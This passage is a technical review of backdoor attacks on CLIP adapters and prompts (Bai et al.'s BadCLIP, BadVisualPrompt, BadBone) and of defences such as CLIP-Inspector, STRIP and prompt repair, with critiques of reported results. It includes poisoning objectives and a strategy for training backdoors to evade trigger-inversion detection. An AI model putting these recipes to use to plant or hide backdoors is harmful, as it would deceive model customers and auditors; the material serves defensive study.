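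Xiang and colleagues do not say what replaced the malicious prompt in the last two rows. Their default is the template "a photo of a {}", so they probably did not test the trigger with a benign context generator. They also do not report accuracy on triggered images, so the trigger might still have caused other mistakes. They do not describe how they trained the trigger or how strong it was, and an attacker who optimised it harder might have produced a pattern with more effect on its own.

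It would also be useful to repeat the test on datasets where clean CLIP's margins are small, such as aircraft models.

### A conflicting result in the same audit

DIFE mainly examines what happens when someone reuses an attacked model for a different task. Xiang and colleagues keep each model fixed and change only how a later system uses it. If the trigger cannot enter that system, or the system cannot express the target, they mark the combination as not applicable instead of counting it as a failed attack. The table shows three uses in which the trigger is in the image.

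| Attack | Classification with standard prompts | Image-text retrieval | New classifier trained on image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 0.01% | 99.96% |
| Liang et al.'s BadCLIP | 99.94% | 0.01% | 99.92% |
| Carlini and Terzis's data poisoning | 100.00% | 0.01% | 100.00% |
| Bai et al.'s BadCLIP | 9.73% | 0.10% | 100.00% |

The results in the first column match those of the two-by-two test. When standard prompts replace the malicious one, Bai et al.'s BadCLIP does no better than chance, while the three attacks on the encoders succeed almost every time.

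A rate near zero on the retrieval test is weak evidence about where a backdoor is. Xiang and colleagues cite the 0.10% as evidence that Bai and colleagues' attack depends on its own prompt. But the other three attacks score even lower on retrieval, although their backdoors are in the image encoder and need no special prompt.

The 100% in the last column is hard to explain. The new classifier takes only image features as input, and the malicious prompt does not affect them. If the image encoder is frozen, clean CLIP would produce the same features. The trigger alone would then have to make the new classifier assign every image to the target class, even though the same features gave 9.73% with standard prompts. A new classifier could respond to a feature shift that has little effect on predictions made with CLIP's text features, but it is unlikely to do so for every image and always in favour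 of the attacker's class.

The number may belong to a different test. When Xiang and colleagues check that each reproduced attack works as intended, they list this one as "CIFAR-10 downstream classification" using the prompt and trigger together, with a 100% success rate and 97.92% clean accuracy. They use nearly the same name, downstream visual classification, for the test with a new classifier, so they may have entered the original attack's result in the wrong column. If so, the attack would not work on image features alone, which would resolve the conflict.

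Their reproduction may instead have changed the image encoder. They never state which weights they trained for this attack. Another test, in which CLIP picks the image that best matches a text query from a fixed group of ten, gives some reason to suspect that the encoder changed. Clean CLIP picked a target image in 38.41% of 1,005 groups, while the reproduced model did so in 35.32%. Two models with identical encoders should make identical choices given the same query and prompt, so the difference of 31 groups means that the encoders, the query or the prompt changed. In a similar test with 500 groups of generated images, the difference was a single group.

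The high clean accuracy is poor evidence that the image encoder was retrained. BadTextTower, an attack developed by Xiang and colleagues, retrains only the text encoder and reached 97.97% clean accuracy. A learned prompt also works by changing the text features, so it could presumably reach a similar accuracy with a frozen image encoder.

A misplaced result is the simpler explanation for the 100%, since it doesn't require a trigger that has no effect with standard prompts to work perfectly with a new classifier. Comparing the reproduced image encoder with OpenAI's would settle the question. Xiang and colleagues made this comparison for BadTextTower and found a maximum difference of about 0.0000002, but they do not report one for Bai et al.'s BadCLIP. If the encoder did change, the two-by-two result would reflect both a malicious prompt and an altered base model, which is a different attack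 from the one Bai and colleagues published.

### How strong a pattern can be without an add-on

Clean CLIP models are vulnerable to universal perturbations. Huang, Erfani and colleagues optimised one pattern on a pool of 64 CLIP encoders and then applied it to nine others, including OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. They measure success as the share of the original accuracy that the pattern destroys, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75% success.

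| Pattern | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | Food101 | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on one encoder | 72.7% | 19.2% | 49.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| Optimised on a pool of 64 encoders | 87.6% | 57.1% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 75.6% |

CIFAR-10 was among the easiest datasets to disrupt, so a strong universal perturbation should have had a visible effect there. The trigger's failure on CIFAR-10 in Xiang and colleagues' test is therefore stronger evidence against it being such a perturbation than a failure on a harder dataset would be.

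However, it is hard to tell from these results how often a targeted universal perturbation would succeed against a known CLIP model at the limit in Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, which allows each colour value to change by up to 4 out of 255. Huang, Erfani and colleagues allow changes of up to 12, and a weaker pattern would do less damage. The figures in the table also count any mistake as a success, whereas a trigger must produce one particular class. On the other hand, the attacker did not know the nine test encoders, while a malicious adaptation provider can optimise the trigger on the exact encoder that the customer uses.

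Attackers can lower CLIP's accuracy within that limit by tailoring the noise to each image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) tests such attacks on 16 datasets, with ten optimisation steps per image. Adding random noise of the same size to the attacked images did not restore any of the lost accuracy. The same noise did little harm to clean images, so the harm comes from the direction of the change rather than its size.

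This helps in judging Bai et al.'s BadCLIP on the datasets that Xiang and colleagues did not test. A universal perturbation's success should depend heavily on optimisation and the noise limit. But the attack worked about as well when the limit was 1, when the trigger-only phase was omitted and, in Jindal and colleagues' tests, when the trigger was stronger, unoptimised noise. These results suggest that the attack relies mostly on the malicious context generator, and that the trigger is mainly a signal for the generator to detect.

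### Harder cases

Other attacks are further from a pure backdoor, or the measurement needed to tell is missing. The table shows the test applied to results from the earlier sections, with the DIFE result for comparison.

| Attack | Trigger with clean add-on | Trigger with malicious add-on | Trigger's share, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, CIFAR-10 | 9.98% | 100.00% | 0 |
| Pixel border on CLIP, plain patch | 9.93% | 99.99% | 0 |
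| Pixel border on CLIP, optimised patch | 9.97% | 99.94% | 0 |
| Pixel border on ResNet-50, optimised patch | 26.60% | 61.56% | about a third |
| ShadowFPT, Caltech101 | 49.75%, with an earlier version of the patch | 90.36% | about half or more |
| Fixed text prompt, seen classes | not tested | 95.31% | unknown |

The plain black-and-white patch is the clearest case, because nobody searched for pixels that would mislead the model. The test is still necessary for unoptimised triggers, because a patch can cover part of the object and strong noise can blur it, so a clean model may make mistakes that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

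An optimised trigger can still produce a pure backdoor, as it did on CLIP, or a mixture of backdoor and adversarial perturbation, as it did on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, the success rate would still be well over twice the baseline if a clean border replaced the malicious one.

ShadowFPT is harder to classify because the 49.75% comes from the patch before the attacker retrained it. The retrained patch might do much better than that with a clean prompt.

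For the fixed text prompt, the trigger's success rate with a clean CoOp prompt is missing. The attack's failure on unseen classes cannot substitute for this measurement, because a universal perturbation optimised against one list of class names might also fail against another.

### What replacing the add-on can fix

If the attack needs both the trigger and the malicious add-on, the customer can stop it by replacing the add-on. In the DIFE test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to chance, and the base model needed no repair.

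If the trigger also works on clean CLIP, the weakness is in the base model. Inspecting the add-on may reveal nothing, and replacing it would not help. The attacker does not need to deceive a customer or take part in training, since the same pattern would work against anyone who uses that version of CLIP. A defence has to act on the images or the encoder. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* proposes altering each incoming image again to counteract the attacker's change. This consistently improved accuracy under image-specific attacks at a perturbation limit of 4, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points on average.

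A low $R_{01}$ means only that the tested trigger rarely misleads clean CLIP. The attacker optimised that trigger to work with the malicious add-on, so other patterns would probably mislead clean CLIP more effectively. A customer who replaces the add-on is safe from the tested trigger but remains as exposed to universal perturbations as any other CLIP user.

A customer usually cannot run the test, because only the attacker has the trigger. The customer would first have to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, and this search can also find universal perturbations in a model with no backdoor.

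## Detecting and removing the backdoor

A customer who receives an add-on has the file and perhaps some images from the task, but not the trigger. Most defences were designed for cases where the attacker had trained or poisoned a whole model. Their assumptions often fail when the backdoor is in a small add-on and CLIP's encoders are clean.

### Why older defences fail

**They expect a small trigger.** Neural Cleanse, the best-known form of trigger inversion, looks for a patch that sends every image to one class, and repeats the search for each class $c$:

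$$\min_{m,q}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p\big(c\mid(1-m)\odot x+m\odot q\big)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ selects the pixels to replace, $q$ holds the new colours, and the last term keeps the mask small. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, with an anomaly index above 2, the method flags a backdoor. This works well when the trigger is a square in the corner of the image, but Bai and colleagues' trigger changes every pixel slightly, so no small mask can reproduce it.

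The search also puts no limit on how much each selected pixel changes, so it can find a working patch even in a clean model. When Jindal and colleagues ran it on Caltech101, the patch for the target class had a success rate above 99% with or without a backdoor. The backdoor reduced the mask size, which is roughly the number of pixels covered, from 9,875 to 3,836. But mask sizes already varied widely in the clean model, where the largest was over 17,000.

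Other methods are designed to find a corrupted encoder by examining the features it produces. Prompt learning leaves both encoders unchanged, so a test of the encoders alone must give the same result for a clean model and a backdoored one.

Some defences search the training set for suspicious images, so they need access to the poisoned data. A customer of a tuning service doesn't have that access, because the customer sends clean images and gets back an add-on, while the provider keeps the poisoned copies. Customers who train their own add-on on images from someone else can search those images. SABRE-FL gets around a similar problem in federated learning by requiring clients to send in their image features.

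Other defences check each image as it arrives. These can work without any of the three assumptions, but they test the image rather than the add-on, so a customer can't use them to decide whether to accept the add-on.

### Tests on Bai et al.'s BadCLIP

Bai and colleagues tested their attack against six defences on Caltech101. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model a very low anomaly index, similar to that of clean CLIP. Under the usual rule, an index above 2 indicates a backdoor, so Neural Cleanse did not detect this one. The paper states the rule the wrong way round, with an index below 2 indicating a backdoor.

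The second defence prunes channels, the separate feature detectors within a layer, whose output is unusually sensitive to changes in the input. A setting $u$ determines how far above the layer's average a channel's sensitivity must be for the channel to be removed, so a smaller $u$ removes more channels. Pruning enough channels to remove the backdoor also reduced clean accuracy considerably. Bai and colleagues say this happens when $u>3$, which conflicts with their explanation of the setting and is presumably a slip for $u<3$. They also do not say which layers they pruned. If these were in the image encoder, the pruning damaged a clean network, because the backdoor was located elsewhere.

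Three other defences, including CleanCLIP and FT-SAM, continue training the model on clean data. CleanCLIP combines the usual matching of images and texts with separate training for each encoder. FT-SAM fine-tunes with an optimiser that favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, seen | ASR, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
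| None | 97.8% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 97.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| FT-SAM | 96.1% | 99.1% | 95.5% | 97.8% |

All three improved accuracy on unseen classes by about two points, but none removed the backdoor. One likely reason is that clean images barely activate the malicious part of the context generator. A hidden unit that outputs zero for every clean image, as in the earlier example, receives no training signal from those images, so its weights stay unchanged.

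The sixth defence, TeCo, checks incoming images by comparing how robust the model's answer is to different kinds of image corruption. Its AUROC was 0.55. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

These tests cover one dataset, and the team that ran them had an interest in showing that its attack resists defences. Later results from Jindal and colleagues agree with the tests on Neural Cleanse and on fine-tuning with clean images.

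### Tests on BadVisualPrompt

Huang and colleagues tested seven defences against BadVisualPrompt, their attack that hides a backdoor in a border of pixels added to the image. Neural Cleanse failed here too, although the trigger was a small patch of the kind it is designed to find. With the standard threshold, it missed many backdoored prompts on the three image classifiers and raised many false alarms on CLIP. About half the time, its verdict did not match the patch it reconstructed. In one case the anomaly index was 1.82, so the model passed, although the search had found the trigger in the correct corner. In another the index was 3.73, so the model was flagged, but the reconstructed patch was in the wrong place.

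Two detectors that learn from examples worked almost perfectly on CLIP. Huang and colleagues trained 340 clean and 340 backdoored borders on CIFAR-10, varying the size and position of the trigger and the share of poisoned images. MNTD, an existing method, learns to recognise a backdoored model from its outputs on specially tuned images. It reached an AUROC of 1.0, or 0.995 when the test triggers were in positions absent from its training. The second detector is a small image classifier that takes as input the border itself, placed around a blank image. It was 100% accurate in both tests, and also when the attacker had optimised the trigger.

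Both detectors need about 60 training prompts for stable results. Each prompt takes about seven hours to train, so training 60 one after another would take about 420 hours. Huang and colleagues argue that a customer with the resources to do this would not need a tuning service. But an independent auditor or a model-sharing site could train a detector once and use it for many customers. It is less certain that one detector would work for many tasks, because all the prompts in this test came from one dataset and one base model, and the backdoors used only black-and-white or optimised patches. PEFTGuard, which classifies LoRA files by their weights, often did little better than chance on attacks it had not been trained on.

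STRIP blends each incoming image with 100 random clean ones and measures how much the predictions vary. Predictions for a normal photograph of a dog vary widely when it is blended with images of cars and ships, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. SentiNet cuts out the region that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto other images to see whether their predicted class changes. The table shows how both methods performed on CLIP.

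| Detector | Trigger | Triggered images wrongly accepted | Clean images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | plain patch | 1.35% | 1.15% |
| STRIP | optimised patch | 3.30% | 1.15% |
| SentiNet | plain patch | 35.20% | 9.10% |
| SentiNet | optimised patch | 99.70% | 6.50% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that all seven defences are ineffective or impractical, which is too harsh on STRIP. They did get past it with a weaker attack on ResNet-50, where STRIP wrongly accepted 87.20% of triggered images, but that attack succeeded only 61.56% of the time. On CLIP, STRIP worked against both triggers. Its main drawback is that the model must process 100 extra images for every image it classifies. Neither Bai et al. nor Jindal et al. tried STRIP, so we also don't know how well it would detect the faint noise in Bai et al.'s BadCLIP.

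Cleaning the images worked badly. DAPAS passes each image through a network trained to remove noise. On CLIP it reduced ASR from 99.99% to 4.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.66% to 40.65%. Against the optimised patch, ASR was still 53.42%.

### Deleting the add-on

The last of the seven defences, Fine-Pruning, usually removes inactive neurons. Huang and colleagues adapted it to remove the border's pixels, starting with those closest to zero. On the three image classifiers, ASR dropped substantially only after they had removed more than 70% of the pixels, and clean accuracy fell too. On CLIP, clean accuracy held up even with the entire border removed.

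Deleting the add-on works without a detector or knowledge of the trigger, but only if the add-on is separate from the base model. It also returns the customer to plain CLIP, and the resulting loss in performance depends heavily on the task. The table compares Bai et al.'s BadCLIP with plain CLIP on some of the same datasets.

| Classes | With backdoored prompt | Plain CLIP | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
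| Satellite images, seen | 86.33% | 56.48% | −29.9 points |
| Textures, seen | 74.93% | 53.24% | −21.7 |
| Flowers, seen | 93.13% | 72.08% | −21.1 |
| ImageNet, seen | 75.67% | 72.43% | −3.2 |
| Caltech101, seen | 97.83% | 96.84% | −1.0 |
| Food, seen | 89.60% | 90.10% | +0.5 |
| All 11 datasets, seen | 79.55% | 69.34% | −10.2 |
| All 11 datasets, unseen | 69.86% | 74.22% | +4.4 |

Someone classifying dishes or everyday objects could delete the prompt and lose almost no accuracy, but for satellite images they would lose the 30 points the prompt added. The loss can be greater with pixel prompts, since plain CLIP scored only 5.1% on house numbers in Bahng and colleagues' tests. In such cases the customer would have to train a clean replacement, find another provider or try to repair the add-on.

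### How CLIP-Inspector works

In April 2026, Jindal and colleagues published CLIP-Inspector, a trigger-inversion method designed for prompts generated from the image. It assumes the auditor has the model's weights and a list of possible target classes, but no images from the customer's task.

1. The auditor collects 1,000 unlabelled images of things that are not on the list. Jindal and colleagues took theirs from Open Images, a public collection.
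2. For each class, the auditor starts with random noise of at most 4 out of 255 per colour value and adjusts it to push all the images towards that class. One pass through the images takes about 32 steps.
3. The auditor adds the finished noise to other images and measures how often the model picks the class.
4. The classes receive anomaly scores, and the auditor reports a backdoor if one of them stands out.

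The search in the second step minimises a margin loss. For class $c$ and a batch of images $B$,

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq c}s_j(x+\delta)\Big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4$$

where $s_j$ is the model's similarity score for class $j$, computed with the delivered prompt. The loss is negative when class $c$ leads its strongest rival on average, and it ignores all the weaker ones. In a test on four datasets with Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, noise found this way activated the backdoor 91.09% of the time. Ordinary classification loss gave 81.45%, and simply maximising the target's score gave 77.66%.

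A backdoored class should have a high success rate $A_c$ and a low average loss $L_c$. The anomaly score combines them, using each measure's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the classes:

$$S_c=\frac{A_c-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}-\frac{L_c-\mu_L}{\sigma_L},\qquad z_c=\frac{S_c-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

The model fails the audit if the highest $z_c$ is 2 or more. On Caltech101, for example, the target class had a success rate of 7.5% and a loss of 5.2 in the clean model, compared with 94.7% and −8.2 in the backdoored one.

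This design addresses the problem that trigger inversion can find universal perturbations even in a clean model. Thirty-two steps with faint noise are apparently too few to find a strong perturbation there. In the clean Caltech101 model, the best noise pattern for any class worked on 34% of images, while Neural Cleanse found patches that worked on almost all images.

The threshold of 2 looks low, however. If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. When discussing one later test, Jindal and colleagues treat a score as invalid if the reconstructed noise works on less than half of the images. This rule may prevent most of these false alarms, but the published algorithm does not include it. They also report some scores above 13, although no value among 50 can be more than 7 standard deviations from the mean. These scores must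 be values of $S_c$ rather than $z_c$, so it is unclear which they compared with the threshold.

### How well it detects backdoors

Jindal and colleagues trained five models on each of ten datasets: a clean CoCoOp model, one with Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, and three with older triggers adapted to prompt learning. Of the older triggers, Blended mixes a visible noise pattern into the image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and SIBA makes faint changes to 1,600 pixels. The table shows how well each attack worked and how many of its ten target classes each detector identified. The detector Pixel Backdoor resembles Neural Cleanse but is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

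| Attack | ASR: seen / unseen | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel Backdoor | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai et al.'s BadCLIP | 99.04% / 96.70% | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Blended | 99.73% / 97.65% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| WaNet | 92.52% / 81.64% | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| SIBA | 66.30% / 52.18% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

CLIP-Inspector finds triggers that look quite different from the faint noise it reconstructs. On Caltech101, this noise even outperformed the SIBA trigger on seen classes (92.69% against 63.52%), probably because it can use every pixel. Against WaNet it reached only 73.33%, which would make sense if added noise can only roughly imitate a warp.

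CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of the 50 models correctly. Labelling every model "backdoored" would have been right for 40 of them, so the AUROC is more informative. CLIP-Inspector scored 0.973, Pixel Backdoor 0.687 and Neural Cleanse 0.495. Across all the models, CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged 3 classes, compared with 55 for Pixel Backdoor and 140 for Neural Cleanse. It scanned 50 classes in less than an hour on one A100 graphics card, while the older methods needed six to eight hours.

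The three errors were a false alarm on the clean aircraft model and two missed backdoors (WaNet on textures and Bai et al.'s BadCLIP on satellite images). The per-class counts also imply that CLIP-Inspector correctly flagged the WaNet model for satellite images as backdoored but identified the wrong target.

Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to tasks whose classes are hard to tell apart, and argue that nobody would bother to backdoor such a poor model. That explanation does not fit the satellite images, where the backdoored model scored 91.40% on seen classes. The search had also worked there, since the reconstructed noise was effective on 99.60% of images in a separate test. The target was probably hard to single out because other classes also scored highly, and this dataset has only ten classes to compare.

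The test also included only ten clean models. One false alarm among ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%, and the false-alarm rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 add-ons had backdoors, an auditor with a 10% false-alarm rate and the detection rate from this test would flag 9 or 10 backdoored add-ons and 99 clean ones.

The number of classes is another practical problem. For large datasets, Jindal and colleagues scanned 50 candidate classes and made sure the target was among them. A real auditor would not know the target, and a random 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would include it only one time in 20. Scanning all 1,000 would take up to about 20 hours at the reported speed, which is still feasible for a single audit.

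The images are easier to obtain. Using images from the customer's own task raised the average success rate of the reconstructed noise only from 95.3% to 98.6%. Having too few images had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 89.2% with 500 images and about 60% with 100.

CLIP-Inspector also identified three models whose image encoder had a backdoor, so a positive result could come from a backdoor in either the add-on or the base model.

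### An attacker who expects the test

A provider who knows about CLIP-Inspector could train the backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger. Jindal and colleagues tried this by adding a second phase to Bai et al.'s BadCLIP. The trigger $\delta$ now stays fixed, $\eta$ is random noise that changes it slightly, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x+\delta+\eta)\big]$$

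The last term teaches the model to give the correct class $y$ when the trigger is slightly wrong. This also weakened the real trigger, whose ASR fell to 64.07% on seen classes and 48.02% on unseen ones.

Jindal and colleagues call detection of this attack reliable in the main text of their paper, but in the supplement they report only eight detections in ten models. The score was too low on satellite images. On human actions, the reconstructed noise worked on only 30.96% of images, so they discarded the result. By the same rule, they should also have discarded the result for textures, where the noise worked on 31.54% of images. That would leave seven detections.

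Training against random changes did not close off the backdoor as the attacker intended, evidently because it left other patterns that a directed search could still find. On ImageNet, the reconstructed noise worked on 98.83% of images, while the real trigger worked on 71.68% of seen-class images. A better-prepared attacker could run CLIP-Inspector during training and teach the model to ignore the patterns it finds. Jindal and colleagues did not test this, so their claim that any attempt to evade detection would harm the attack rests on a single strategy. A success rate of 64% may also be enough for an attacker who can submit several images.

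Triggers that are real objects or concepts are also untested. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* described such an attack in 2025, though Jindal and colleagues later wrote that nobody had demonstrated one on CLIP. Noise patterns may never resemble this kind of trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor.

### Repairing the prompt

The reconstructed noise can also help remove the backdoor. The defender adds it to clean images from the task, keeps their correct labels and briefly fine-tunes the prompt on them. Across five attacks and ten datasets, this lowered mean ASR from 84.37% to 6.10%, while mean clean accuracy went from 80.61% to 80.82%.

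To check that the reconstructed noise was responsible, Jindal and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with clean images alone, with random noise, and with noise reconstructed for a class other than the target. The table gives the ASR after each.

| Attack | Before | Clean images | Random noise | Noise for wrong class | Noise for target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai et al.'s BadCLIP | 99.0% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
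| The same, trained to evade detection | 64.1% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 7.6% |
| WaNet | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% |
| SIBA | 66.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Average | 84.4% | 64.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 6.1% |

Any further training removed SIBA. For the other attacks, only noise aimed at the attacker's target class worked well, so a defender has to identify that class before repairing the model. The results also suggest that an attacker who trains the model to ignore reconstructed noise would probably weaken the real trigger too.

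Liu and colleagues claim that nobody can remove VIPER's backdoor without destroying its usefulness. In these prompts, however, the backdoor could be separated from the useful function with almost no loss of performance. This shows that the two functions can remain separable even when a small network is trained for both at once. The result does not refute the claim about VIPER, whose generator is much larger and works inside the image encoder rather than on the text prompt.

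Unlike detection, repair needs labelled images. A customer who has them could instead discard the suspect prompt and train a clean one, without relying on the detector to identify the right class. Repair makes most sense for a customer with too few images to train a new prompt, but Jindal and colleagues do not report the minimum number repair needs.

### Clean prompts for a poisoned encoder

Some defences with similar names address the opposite problem, in which the base model has the backdoor and the defender trains a clean prompt to suppress it.

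Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, do this with text prompts. Their method, class-wise prompt tuning, gives every class its own context vectors. For each clean training image $x$, it first finds the most likely wrong class and picks an image $x'$ from that class. It then searches for noise that imitates a trigger:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x')\big)$$

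This moves the image features away from the original image and towards the other class. The method then trains the context vectors so that the model classifies the image correctly both with and without the noise. This can work because the features of triggered images lie near those of the target class's real images but do not fully overlap with them, so better-placed text features can separate the two groups. Across seven attacks on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, mean ASR fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 59%.

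In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) insert learned tokens into the later layers of the image encoder. They train these tokens with two goals: to classify clean images correctly and to make the features at each of those layers as different as possible from the original ones. The encoder should then keep only the features the task needs, without traces of a trigger. Ordinary visual prompt tuning, which lacks the second goal, did not help because clean images contain no trigger to learn from.

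Both teams tested Liang et al.'s BadCLIP on ImageNet and compared their results with CleanCLIP's. They used different versions of CLIP, so rows can be compared only within the same test.

| Test | Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | none | 58.72% | 98.81% |
| | CleanCLIP | 57.71% | 94.44% |
| | class-wise prompt tuning | 59.18% | 0.54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | none | 61.33% | 99.83% |
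| | CleanCLIP | 57.55% | 89.70% |
| | Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning | 61.81% | 2.76% |

The seven attacks in Kong and colleagues' test and the six in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison all poison the encoders. Both papers cite Bai et al.'s BadCLIP only as related work. Either method's result against BadCLIP would be weak evidence about the method, because applying it would replace the malicious text prompt with a new or hand-written one. In Xiang and colleagues' audit, that replacement alone reduced the attack's success to chance.

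BDetCLIP, a 2024 detector for CLIP, checks images at test time by comparing the model's responses to different text prompts. Jindal and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they wanted to judge models before use, and Bai and colleagues did not test it either. BDetCLIP may miss a backdoor planted through prompt learning if it replaces the delivered prompt with its own texts, because the trigger would then have little effect.

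## What a verified base model does and does not guarantee

A customer who cannot reconstruct the trigger can still check whether the base model is the one OpenAI published. If it is, the following argument looks reassuring:

1. The base weights match the official release.
2. The official release has no backdoor.
3. Adaptation did not change the base weights.
4. So the delivered classifier has no backdoor.

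The conclusion does not follow from the three premises because they cover only the base model, and the classifier also includes an add-on. Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, for example, puts its backdoor entirely in the add-on. The premises do support the weaker but still useful conclusion that if the classifier has a backdoor, it is not in the base weights.

Even if the add-on is also clean, that does not quite guarantee a clean classifier. A classifier also includes the code that connects its parts, and Guo, Hu and colleagues inserted a lookup table into CLIP without changing any trained weights. Two parts that are harmless alone can also produce a backdoor together. In SWARM, the 50 ordinary tokens do no harm until the provider attaches the switch token.

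Comparing files cannot test the assumption that the official release is clean, because there is no cleaner copy to compare it with.

### A backdoor that survives honest prompt training

The attacker in *BadBone*, a paper from May 2026, supplies the base model and has to plan for a pixel border that the customer has not trained yet. The base weights $\theta$ must work with the customer's border $\phi$, but the border will depend on the weights. The paper writes this as a two-level optimisation:

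$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \ell_{\text{prompt}}(\theta^*,\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{poison}}(\theta,\phi)$$

The prompt loss is ordinary classification error on the customer's kind of images. The poisoning loss has three parts:

$$\ell_{\text{poison}}=\gamma\,\ell_{\text{triggered}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{ImageNet}}$$

They push triggered images towards the target class, keep clean task images in their own classes and preserve the model's original skill on ImageNet. All three weights are 1 in the main tests. Since the exact problem is hard to solve, the attacker alternates between two steps:

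1. Freeze the base model and train a border on it, as the customer would.
2. Freeze the border and fine-tune the base model with the poisoning loss.

The attacker then discards the border and publishes the base model. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's attack success rate (ASR) was 79.72% after one round and 97.64% after the default two rounds, which took about 11.5 hours on an A100 graphics card.

The main experiments used three image classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and BiT-M. The attacker and the customer each had half of a task's training images, and the trigger was a white 10 × 10 square in the corner of a 224 × 224 image. The table shows the results for a customer who trained an honest border on ResNet-50.

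| Task | Clean accuracy: clean / backdoored base model | ASR: clean / backdoored base model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.58% / 91.04% | 12.44% / 98.66% |
| House numbers | 57.91% / 93.16% | 22.96% / 99.19% |
| Satellite images | 75.68% / 95.48% | 10.68% / 96.92% |

The backdoored model is far more accurate than the original on the customer's task, because the attacker also fine-tuned it on clean images of that task. A customer choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the backdoored one. The sign of tampering is a drop in ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to about 72%, which a customer could notice by rerunning the published benchmark.

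The attacker does not need to know the exact form of the prompt. A backdoor trained with a border-shaped prompt still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.28% when the customer trained a square patch instead. Knowing the kind of task matters more. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces and the customer used CIFAR-10, ASR was 79.26%, but clean accuracy was 11.50%, too low for the model to be useful.

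As evidence that the backdoor stays dormant without a learned prompt, the paper reports a test on ImageNet photographs containing the trigger, but the results look wrong. For all three models, the clean and backdoored versions have the same error rate to two decimal places (24.16% for ResNet-50). But the backdoored ResNet-50 misclassifies about 28% of ImageNet photographs without the trigger, so adding the trigger, a white square, would have had to improve its accuracy by about four points. Most likely, the team measured the clean models twice. The backdoor may well be dormant without a learned prompt, but this test does not show that it is.

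Detection was difficult even with a border in place. Neural Cleanse and ABS, another trigger-reconstruction method, judged all six backdoored models they examined to be clean. MNTD, the detector that learns from examples, caught the two BiT-M models but mostly missed the ResNets. A pruning method called CLP removed the backdoor from ResNet-18, but the team counts it as a failure because clean accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. That seems harsh. A benign border on a clean ResNet-18 scores 54.10%, so the customer lost little more than the accuracy the attack had added.

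In these experiments, the attacker altered models that established software libraries had already published. A customer with the original file could detect the change by comparing checksums, so the customer's mistake would be to assume that the weights match the official release. The altered weights would pass a correct checksum test only if the official publisher were malicious or someone tampered with the weights before publication. For OpenAI's CLIP, that would require a compromise at OpenAI. It is more plausible for a specialised version of CLIP from a small supplier, because the supplier's own file is the official release.

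*BadBone* leaves tests on CLIP to future work, although its team expects the method to work on the image encoder. The backdoor could be easier to find there, because it might respond without any learned prompt. In the models tested, each task class is assigned an arbitrary ImageNet output, so no output stands for "automobile" until someone trains a border with the same assignment. CLIP already has a text feature for "automobile". Honest tuning may not clean a poisoned CLIP, as Zhang, He and colleagues showed with ordinary visual prompt tuning.

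### What each check establishes

The checks available to a customer cover different parts of the classifier, and only some of them concern behaviour.

| Check | Base model | Add-on | Whole classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file is identical to the official release, if the reference value comes from the publisher | The file has not changed since the provider calculated the value | Nothing about behaviour |
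| Signature | Who published the file, and that nobody has changed it since | The same, but a malicious provider can sign a backdoored file | Which signed files belong together, if one signature covers them all |
| Provenance record | The publisher's account of data and training | The provider's account of data, training and base model | How the parts are supposed to fit together |
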